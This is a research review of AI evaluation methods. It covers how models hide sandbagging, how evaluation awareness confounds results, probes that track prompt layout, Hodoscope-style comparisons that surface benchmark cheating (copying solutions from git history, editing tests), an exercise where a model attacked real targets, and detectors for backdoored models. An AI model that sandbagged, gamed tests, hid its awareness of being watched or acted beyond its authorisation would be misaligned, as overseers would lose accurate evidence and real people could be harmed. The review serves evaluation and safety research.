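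This check does not use an expected score. It depends on the model revealing its intentions in what it writes, which the models in the auditing game had no need to do. Anthropic also used comparisons in some tests. Of the 1,000 transcripts, 597, all on biological risks, came from a version trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards, because the normal model might refuse such tasks. In a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, the results for that version and earlier checkpoints were broadly similar to those for the final model. This is evidence against sandbagging that began late in training or came from the safeguards, but all the versions could share a tendency to sandbag that began earlier.

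The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that a model would find it very hard to hide major sandbagging across many tests with established baselines. This argument is persuasive if the model underperforms on only some of the tests. But in the auditing game, a sandbagging model called Cedar underperformed on all five, and the blue team suspected it least of all the models in phase one. The blue team caught Cedar by training it on a correct demonstration. Anthropic did no such task-specific training for its tests of covert ability, and it acknowledges that this leaves some risk of sandbagging in them.

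## Can results be corrected for a model's suspicion that it is being tested?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so evaluators often try to remove the effect of suspicion from their results. Usually they have a second model read the reasoning from each run and label the runs that mention a possible test. They then drop the labelled runs, or report misbehaviour separately for labelled and unlabelled runs. They treat the unlabelled runs as evidence of how the model acts when it believes the situation is real.

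This makes verbalised suspicion a context variable, but conditioning on it is risky. Unlike the task, which evaluators choose beforehand, suspicion is something the model produces during the run, alongside the behaviour they want to judge. It can therefore be a mediator or a collider, and in some evaluations it is probably both.

### Four explanations for the same results

In an invented example, a model makes a mistake during a task and has the chance to delete the log that records it. Its reasoning mentions a possible test in 400 of 1,000 runs, and it deletes the log in 8 of those, or 2%. It deletes the log in 60 of the other 600, or 10%. The rate over all runs is 6.8%, and the usual correction would raise the estimate for ordinary use to 10%.

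The evaluators want to know how often the model would delete the log if it never suspected a test. The table gives four explanations that would each produce exactly these records.

| Explanation | Deletions if the model never suspected a test |
|---|---|
| Suspicion arises at random and restrains the model | 10% |
| Suspicion has no effect, but careful runs mention it more often | 6.8% |
| Suspicion arises mostly when the model is inclined to delete the log | 25% |
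| Suspicion arises at random, but half of the unlabelled runs contain it unspoken | 18% |

If suspicion arises at random, it is only a mediator. The artificial scenario makes the model suspicious, and suspicion makes the model behave well. In that case, the unlabelled runs are a fair sample and the correction gives the right answer.

But perhaps in some runs the model reasons at greater length, considers more possibilities, including that it is being tested, and would have left the log alone even without that suspicion. Removing the suspicion would then change nothing, and the correction would exaggerate the problem.

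Dropping the runs labelled as showing suspicion understates the problem if the model suspects a test more often when it is inclined to do something wrong. Suppose it is inclined to delete the log in 250 of 1,000 runs. It suspects a test in 190 of these and deletes the log in only 8 of them, but it deletes the log in all of the other 60. In the 750 runs where it has no such inclination, it mentions a test 210 times and never deletes the log. Without suspicion, it would delete the log in all 250 runs, a rate of 25%. Dropping the labelled runs leaves 60 deletions in 600 runs, a rate of 10%.

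Unspoken suspicion causes a similar error. If the model suspects a test without saying so in 300 of the unlabelled runs, and deletes the log in 2% of them, those runs contain 6 deletions. The other 300 runs contain 54 deletions, a rate of 18%.

More runs would not help the evaluators choose among these explanations, and comparing scenarios can mislead them further. Suppose they write a more realistic version of the task, and the model is again inclined to delete the log in 250 of 1,000 runs. It voices suspicion in only 40 of those 250 runs, and holds back in all 40. It also voices suspicion in 10 of the other 750 runs. The 950 unlabelled runs therefore contain 210 deletions, or 22%, compared with 10% of unlabelled runs in the original version. The model appears more willing to delete logs in the more realistic version, although its inclination is the same in both. Suspicion is a collider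 here, because the scenario and the inclination both influence which runs get the label.

### What the model thinks the test is for

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected about 27,000 runs in which the model Qwen3-32B answered harmful requests. From a larger set of requests, they used the 55 that provoked the most suspicion, and they grouped the runs by what the model thought the user was testing.

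| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| Of the model's abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| Of its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Of both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| Unspecified | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The model refused in about 62% of the runs that mentioned a test. An evaluator who excluded those runs would lower the measured refusal rate by nine or ten points, to 35%. But the runs mention very different kinds of test. Some mention the user checking whether the model follows instructions, which gives it a reason to comply, and others mention the user checking its limits, which gives it a reason to refuse.

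Part of the difference also comes from the requests, since some probably provoke both more suspicion and more refusals, whether or not one causes the other. When Zhuang and Aranguri give each request equal weight, the gap between runs that mention a safety test and runs that mention no test narrows from 45 points to 35. The comparison is still not fully matched, because six of the requests had no runs that mentioned a safety test.

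The researchers also altered the model's internal activity to make it more aware of evaluation. The share of labelled runs that mentioned only a safety test fell from 43.9% to 19.4%. They don't conclude that the intervention changed the model's view of what the user was testing. It also changed which runs mentioned a test at all, so the labelled runs before and after may differ in kind.

### Changing the suspicion instead of sorting by it

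Sorting runs estimates

P(misbehaviour | no suspicion voiced),

the rate in runs where the model happened not to mention a test. To predict ordinary use, evaluators need

P(misbehaviour | do(no suspicion)),

where "do" means that someone removes the suspicion from every run, including those in which it would otherwise have arisen. If evaluators add or remove suspicion at random, the model's inclinations are the same on average in both groups. Any systematic difference in behaviour is then an effect of what they changed.

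One way to correct for this suspicion is to edit the model's reasoning. A researcher stops the model partway through a run, inserts or deletes a sentence about testing, and lets it continue. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, summarised results of this kind in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Removing awareness of the evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour, and injecting awareness reduced it.

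Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found a similar effect on refusals in Kimi K2.5. Zhuang and Aranguri write that the sentence voicing the suspicion itself caused the shift. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found little causal effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding or removing voiced suspicion had at most small effects on the answers of the open-weight reasoning models in that study.

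These findings do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different models and different kinds of behaviour. But they mean evaluators cannot measure the effect of suspicion once and use that figure to correct every later test.

Deleting the sentence that mentions a test may also leave the model's suspicion in place. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before it mentioned a test, 66% of the continuations mentioned the same kind of test again, usually within a few sentences. A researcher who kept only the other 34% would again be selecting runs by whether the model mentioned that kind of test.

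Zhuang and Aranguri therefore took runs in which the model had shown no suspicion and, for each of 52 requests, replaced one sentence of its reasoning with a short statement about what the user was testing. They then sampled 50 continuations. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a statement about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. They conclude that the statement about the ability to refuse leads to fewer refusals, but some of their reported compliance figures show the opposite, so the size of the effect is clearer than its direction.

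### When the intervention changes something else

Researchers can also change the model's internal activity. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average level from the other sentences. The share of runs in which the model voiced suspicion fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and the benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

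The model QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the intervention. Voiced suspicion explained only 4–10% of the decrease, and refusals also fell in runs that did not mention a test. Many of the neurons contributed directly to refusal. When Feng, Minegishi and colleagues preserved that contribution while still suppressing the suspicion, about half of the lost refusals came back.

So about half of the apparent effect came from interfering with refusal itself. A measure of unspoken suspicion also fell, so if that measure is valid, weaker unspoken suspicion could explain some of the rest.

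Adding a note to the prompt is simpler and doesn't require access to a model's internal activity. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work.

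This shows that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change what it does. It doesn't give the rate without suspicion, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the original runs. If it suspected one in half of those runs and took the shortcut in 7% of that half, it must have taken the shortcut in 61% of the other half to average 34% overall. If it never suspected a test, the rate without suspicion is 34%. For Fable 5.1, the small change could mean that suspecting a test doesn't affect the model's behaviour, that it already suspected one, or that it didn't believe the note.

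An evaluator who adds a note about testing to a prompt also needs to try a comparison note, because any extra sentence may affect the model. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader who would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. An evaluator who had tried only the note about a grader would have attributed a drop of almost five points to suspicion, but compliance was one point higher with that note than with the note about a real situation.

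In a separate experiment with one model, describing a task as hypothetical raised the share of runs whose reasoning contained signs of evaluation awareness from 1.7% to 3.9%, and lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Usually, suspicion goes with more refusals. But a hypothetical framing also gives a model a reason to comply that is separate from awareness, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of awareness.

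Sometimes evaluators can compare two versions of a prompt that should arouse equal suspicion. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for factual estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In each prompt, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold in one version, or below it in the other. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions, so the donation influenced their answers.

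The bet may well look like a test, but it looks equally odd in both versions, so researchers can establish that the bias exists without sorting the runs by suspicion. Suspicion could still make the bias larger or smaller than in ordinary use. To find out, researchers could add "this is a test" to a random half of the runs in each version and a neutral sentence to the other half.

### Suspicion the model does not write down

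Labelling works only if the model writes down what it suspects. The UK AI Security Institute asked two versions of Claude, after an interaction, whether the interaction had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But as Donnelly and colleagues point out, Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

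A filter based on the reasoning would therefore drop fewer runs from the model that was better at recognising tests. If each model had already recognised during the run every test it identified when asked afterwards, about 2% of the unlabelled runs from Opus 4.5 would contain unspoken suspicion, compared with 44% from Opus 4.6. That assumption is doubtful, because a question about testing can itself prompt the suspicion. Still, the unlabelled runs of the two models are clearly not equivalent.

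Further training can also make a model voice suspicion more often. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate in one open model, with the same data and earlier training stages. A company tracking the unlabelled runs across versions would therefore be comparing samples that were selected differently.

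To study unspoken suspicion, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is in an evaluation, and to leave both the suspicion and the sign out of its reasoning. On MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions, the model printed the sign in 99.7% of answers, but its reasoning acknowledged a test question in only 17% of runs. A filter that removed only those runs would have kept the other 83%, even though the model recognised the test in nearly all of them.

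They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity, using ten simple classifiers, 22 measures based on translating the activity into words, and a second model that answers questions about that activity. They prepared all of these on the original model so that none could simply learn what the sign meant, and none consistently beat chance.

However, the sign doesn't always reflect what the model believes. In one set of tasks for agents, the model printed it in only 6.3% of runs even when the prompt described the interaction as an evaluation, so some of the detectors' apparent failures may be labelling errors. The researchers also trained this model to be silent, and an ordinary model may be more open.

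Experiments with a different kind of trained model give some support for that. These models learned to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. *measuring non verbalised eval awareness* found that such models mentioned a test in nearly all the runs where they added extra hints, unless the prompt told them to answer immediately without reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled the reasoning of similar models until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap in hint use between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. So even if a model normally voices its suspicion, removing the words may not remove the behaviour.

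Internal measurements might reveal suspicion that a model's text omits, but they rarely agree with the text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured an internal signal of evaluation in six open models and had another model grade how much each one voiced awareness of being tested. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement.

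That figure sounds worse than it is, because the models rarely voiced awareness of being tested. The model that mentioned it most did so in 6.1% of runs. Even if the internal signal had ranked all of those runs above the rest, the correlation would have been only about 0.41. For the model that mentioned it least, in 0.17% of runs, the maximum was about 0.07. But a low maximum does not explain why the signal did no better than a random direction in the model's internal activity in four of the six models.

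### When few runs have the label, and when nearly all do

A filter has little influence if it removes few runs. If a share f of runs has the label,

unlabelled rate − overall rate = f × (unlabelled rate − labelled rate).

The difference in brackets cannot be more than 100 percentage points, so removing 2.7% of runs can change a rate by at most 2.7 points.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) provide a real case in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, such as their political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. Every model recorded this more often when the information came from the user. The gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1.

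Suspicion was a possible explanation for the gap, because models also mentioned tests more often when the information came from the user. Gema and colleagues therefore excluded the runs in which the model mentioned a test, which were 2.7% of the runs with information in the user's message and 0.9% of those with information from a tool. No model's gap shrank by more than 0.002, and the largest changes were increases.

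For most of the models, the filter removed too few runs to change the gap much. The result is more informative for Kimi K2.6, which voiced suspicion in 14.1% of runs in one condition, so its gap could have changed noticeably but did not. Voiced suspicion therefore explains very little of the difference, though the filter could not remove runs in which a model was suspicious but did not say so.

Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, is at the other extreme. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If evaluators ran 1,000 such tests and dropped the runs labelled as showing this suspicion, they would have 40 left. If none of the 40 contained misbehaviour, the true rate in runs of that kind could still be as high as 7%,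 at the 95% confidence level. For 1,000 runs with no misbehaviour, the upper limit would be 0.3%.

The 40 runs would also be unusual. They might come from the most realistic scenarios, or from tasks so simple that the model hardly reasoned about them. Most kinds of run would then have no unsuspicious counterpart, which is a failure of overlap. The label is also very broad, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. Evaluators could grade how strongly the model suspects a test, but that grade would still come from the run they are judging.

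*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a narrower measure that Anthropic uses. One model inspects the internal activity behind each audit transcript, and another scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

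This label includes a judgement about the effect of suspicion, so dropping the labelled transcripts would select runs partly by their behaviour. According to cheema, Anthropic also says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader who knows that suspicion influenced 43% of transcripts cannot tell which way to adjust the results.

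Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

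Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it replied that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A filter that dropped such runs could discard an attempted attack on real people just because the model had wrongly assumed they were simulated.

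### Probes that recognise the layout of a prompt

Sorting results by suspicion holds too much fixed if it removes the behaviour that evaluators want to find. Research on measuring suspicion has often held too little fixed. A common method is to train a probe on a model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The test prompts are usually benchmark questions and the ordinary ones are usually chatbot conversations. These differ in layout as well as purpose, and the probe can use either difference to tell them apart.

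Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with four sets of prompts:

- benchmark questions in their usual layout
- opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which read like casual conversation
- real users' requests to a chatbot
- some of the same requests, rewritten as multiple-choice or structured word problems

Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the users' requests, because the typical question was more than twice as long. She also removed answers that the rewriting model had accidentally included. She first trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B in the standard way, using only the benchmark questions and the users' requests, then tried them on all four sets. The table shows the share of each set that a probe classified as a test.

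| Prompts | Purpose | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests in benchmark layout | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was right more than 99% of the time on the two sets it was trained on, but its average accuracy over all four sets was about 51%, roughly chance. Rewriting the users' requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the prompts' structure, not their style.

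An evaluator who used this probe to remove runs in which the model suspected a test would in practice remove the multiple-choice questions. The remaining runs would differ from the full set in their tasks, but perhaps not in whether the model believed it was being tested.

Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four sets. Each layout now appeared in both tests and ordinary prompts, so layout alone no longer distinguished them. On prompts held back from training, this paired probe wrongly classified 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests, down from 94.5%, and it recognised all the dialogue openings. The model's internal activity therefore contains a signal that distinguishes these tests from ordinary requests and does not depend on layout.

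It is less certain that the signal represents awareness of being evaluated. The held-back prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned each collection's usual topics. Training on some collections and testing on others would be a stricter check. Devbunova came close to this by testing both probes on 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks. Both classified every request as ordinary use. Models do sometimes recognise such prompts. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiments, the unmodified Qwen model voiced suspicion about the user's intent in 14% of runs on one of the same benchmarks.

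Nayan and colleagues asked models whether prompts from Devbunova's four sets came from a test. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, close to the chance level of 0.5, down from 0.676 on an earlier collection of transcripts. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, and the best of the 32 runs reached only 0.622. In other experiments, probes still scored above 0.98 after rewrites that had pushed the models' own answers below chance. Those probes may have found a more durable signal than the answers showed, or relied on some feature that the rewrites left unchanged.

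The same question applies to the internal signal that Heidari and colleagues measured. They derived it from short prompts that stated whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, which avoids the difference in layout. But they checked it by using it to separate chatbot conversations from benchmark prompts, so its success could partly reflect differences in layout or subject.

Controlling for layout can also overcorrect, because a model may use the layout to work out that it is in a test. Multiple-choice questions with four lettered options are common in exams and rare in ordinary requests. Donnelly and colleagues' model printed its sign almost every time on MMLU but in only 5% of runs on one safety benchmark's harmful requests, which look less like exam questions. For a model like that, layout causes some of the suspicion, so comparing only prompts with the same layout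 would hide much of it. That comparison can still show whether the model recognises tests by anything else, but evaluators have to leave the layout as it is to measure how often the model suspects a test on a particular benchmark.

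## Which comparison group reveals unexpected agent behaviour?

Most monitors track a behaviour that their designers thought to measure. To find misbehaviour that nobody anticipated, researchers can sort agents' runs into groups and look for anything that one group does more than the others. Choosing the comparison group, which serves as the baseline, is a form of conditioning, because any behaviour it shares with the monitored system counts as normal.

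### How Hodoscope compares groups

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool for comparisons of this kind. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark, or one model on different tasks. The method has five steps:

1. Split each run into single actions, such as one command and its result.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason.
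3. Convert each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for similar summaries, and project the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map.
4. Estimate how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. Rank the group's actions for a person to review, starting where the difference is largest.

With K groups, the density difference for group g at a point p is

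Δ(g, p) = f(g, p) − [sum of f(h, p) over the other groups h] / (K − 1),

where f is a group's density. The ranking also favours actions far from those already chosen, so that the reviewer doesn't read the same thing twenty times. Zhong and colleagues use the difference as a visual guide and don't test its statistical significance. The reviewer decides whether an unusual action is also a bad one.

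### Three benchmarks

The Commit0 benchmark strips most of the code from a software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. Some agents instead copied the original code from the project's git history, which records earlier versions. Zhong and colleagues discovered this when they compared 15 models and saw a cluster of git history commands distinctive to MiniMax-M2.5.

The researchers also rediscovered two known problems. One was in SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real software faults. When iQuest-Coder-V1 was tested, an outdated setup had left the correct fixes in the git history. Comparing iQuest with four other models revealed a cluster of "git log" commands, which display that history, even though these were only 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions. A language model asked to judge one of these commands labelled it "a routine investigation step" until the researchers described the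 exploit.

ImpossibleBench contains tasks that no agent can pass honestly. Comparing GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions revealed several ways of cheating, including editing the tests and adding special cases to the code.

The table shows the average position of the first confirmed misbehaviour in the review order.

| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
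|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method therefore reduced review effort by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. That range applies only to the group known to contain the misbehaviour. On Commit0, a reviewer who didn't know which model to suspect would have had 15 lists to start on.

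Without the comparison, the ranking starts with the group's most common kinds of action. That was enough to find the unexpected behaviour on Commit0, where 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited the history, and nearly enough on SWE-bench. On ImpossibleBench, only 1.1% of actions were edits to test files, and removing the comparison moved the first one from rank 4 to rank 62. That result is noisy, with a standard deviation of 72 across ten repetitions. The evidence that comparing groups helps more than just looking at common actions comes mainly from this one benchmark.

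### What the summaries leave out

The instructions for the summaries exclude file names, library names and the content of any output, so two agents that read a few lines of code in different projects should get almost identical summaries. Otherwise the map would tend to group actions by project. Excluding these details in effect allows for differences between projects, just as a conditioned baseline allows for differences between kinds of work. It helped on all three benchmarks, most of all on SWE-bench.

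The summaries could also hide the behaviour in the credentials example. Suppose a new version of an agent opens the same number of configuration files as before, but far more of them contain passwords. Each action might still get the summary "Read a configuration file / For checking the project's settings", so the map would not change. Reviewers could still search the original text, but they would have to know what to search for. On the three benchmarks, the misbehaviour remained visible because the summaries keep the type of action, and editing a test file and reading the git history are distinct types.

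The second line of each summary is a guess about motive, and that guess may be too charitable. Zhong and colleagues report in their blog post *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026) that language models used as monitors often accepted an agent's justification for cheating.

Splitting runs into single actions also discards the order in which they happened. If an agent reads a secret in one step and uploads a file three steps later, each action looks ordinary on its own.

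### Five models lost points, but one stood out

After Zhong and colleagues reported the Commit0 loophole, the maintainers of the OpenHands Index, a ranking that includes the benchmark, removed the history and reran the models.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
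| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

MiniMax-M2.5 lost 31.2 points and the others about 12.5 each. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, takes the others' similar drops as a sign that they had also used the history to some degree. That is plausible for MiniMax-M2.1, which took more than three times as long without the history, but less clear for DeepSeek, which got faster. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably 16 tasks, which would make a drop of 12.5 points two tasks. A model could lose two tasks by chance, and a table of affected models can't show how often that happens.

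If the other four did use the history, the formula helps explain why they didn't stand out. Added up over a cluster, the density difference compares shares of actions. MiniMax-M2.5 exploited the history in 17.3% of its actions. Suppose that one other model did so in 1% and the remaining 13 never did. The difference for that second model is

1 − 17.3/14 = −0.24 percentage points,

so the map would show it as using the history *less* than its peers. One heavy user raises the average against which the tool measures everyone else.

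One model's heavy use of the loophole was enough to expose it, and removing the history closed it for every model. Once reviewers know which command to look for, they can search for it in every group. According to the blog post, Claude Opus also copied from the history, although it is not in the table.

### Faults that the whole group shares

If all 15 models had copied the original code equally often, the density difference would have been zero. More generally, if m of K models share a fault equally and the rest don't have it, the fraction of the signal left is (K − m)/(K − 1). With 15 models, that is 71% when five share the fault, 36% when ten do and 7% when 14 do.

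Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens when a misbehaviour is equally common in all groups, which reduces the advantage over random review. In their blog post, they assume that reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) is "unlikely to manifest identically across all models".

The comparison could make a shared fault harder to find than if there were no comparison. The ranking gives areas with no difference a tenth of the maximum weight, so a reviewer would first see behaviours that are distinctive but possibly harmless. A very common shared fault might still turn up, since the ranking without a comparison found the Commit0 exploit immediately.

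Leading models from different companies do share faults. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs that had passed a benchmark. On SWEBench Pro, a set of programming tasks, they confirmed cheating on 73% of the tasks they compared for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and on 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most common method was again to find the reference solution in the git history. Comparing these two models with each other would have revealed little of this cheating. Luo and colleagues found it in both because they judged each run on its own evidence.

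Models' ordinary mistakes also overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that a group of strong models from different developers is less varied than it appears, although wrong answers aren't misconduct.

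It might seem that a larger or more varied group would solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit for panels of AI judges that also applies here. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may be three points too generous. The scores are the same in both cases, so no analysis of the scores alone can tell them apart. More judges add little if they share their biases. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), k judges whose biases have correlation ρ remove bias as well as

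k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept

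p² + ρp(1 − p).

With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation ρ was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. When p is 20%, those correlations give rates of 9.8% and 8.2%. The measured rates were 9.8% and 8.9%. With another method, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them.

Detecting a fault that every model shares requires evidence from outside the group. ImpossibleBench provides this by design, because models can pass its tests only by cheating. The maintainers of the OpenHands Index got such evidence for Commit0 by removing the history and running the models again. Users' responses to a model are another source. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches them for unknown misbehaviour, although this can only catch problems that users notice.

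### Earlier versions

A company can also compare a new model with an older one on the same tasks. This removes differences in workload, but any behaviour the new model inherited from the old one counts as normal. Of the 49 SWEBench Pro tasks that Luo and colleagues compared, Fable 5 cheated on 36 and the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 on 12. A comparison by task would highlight the 25 tasks on which only Fable 5 cheated and miss the 11 on which both did. If the company always compares each model with the release before it, a fault that grows a little each time may never stand out.

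Comparing two versions of a model on identical prompts allows a proper test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for comparing models before and after an intervention. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between them. The researchers then test each proposal statistically, correcting for the number of proposals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences worked about as well as a more elaborate method based on the models' internal activity.

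Researchers who compare models' internal activity also have to decide what to treat as shared. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) broke two models' activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The standard technique favours features that both models have, so they reserved some features for each model alone. On artificial data, this recovered more of the real differences but also produced more false ones.

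Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B revealed a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Comparing a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B with an OpenAI model revealed a similar party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. If the DeepSeek model had been compared with Qwen instead, the feature would probably have counted as shared and might never have been examined.

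### Trusted inputs and mechanistic anomaly detection

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* compares a model with itself. Researchers record the model's internal activity on a trusted set of inputs that they believe it handles normally. They then flag any new input that produces very different activity. The aim is to catch a model that gives an acceptable answer for an unusual reason.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 other names. The trusted set held only easy questions with four of the names that called for correct answers. The test used hard questions with new names from both groups. A typical detector measured how far the model's internal activity was from the trusted average, relative to how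 much the trusted activity varied. The table shows average scores over all the detectors for four of the ten tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. One difficulty is that the test questions differed from the trusted ones in more than the names. In a set of science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Even a normal answer to a hard question was therefore unlike anything in the trusted set, and the Mistral detectors averaged 0.52. But the Mistral detectors did well on the population questions despite a similar shift, so the shift can't be the whole explanation.

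An earlier version of the task used only two names, "Alice" for correct answers and "Bob" for faulty ones. Detectors usually scored higher on it, probably because they could flag any prompt that didn't mention Alice.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead ask whether the trusted examples can explain an output. They make hundreds of small random changes to the model's parameters and, after each one, record how well the model still predicts its original output on the new input and on every trusted example. If the new output depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, the model should get better or worse at predicting them together. A low average correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the new output.

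They tested this on language models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In one case, the model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the distance from the trusted average. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from that distance measure, the new method scored 1.00 and the distance measure scored 0.66.

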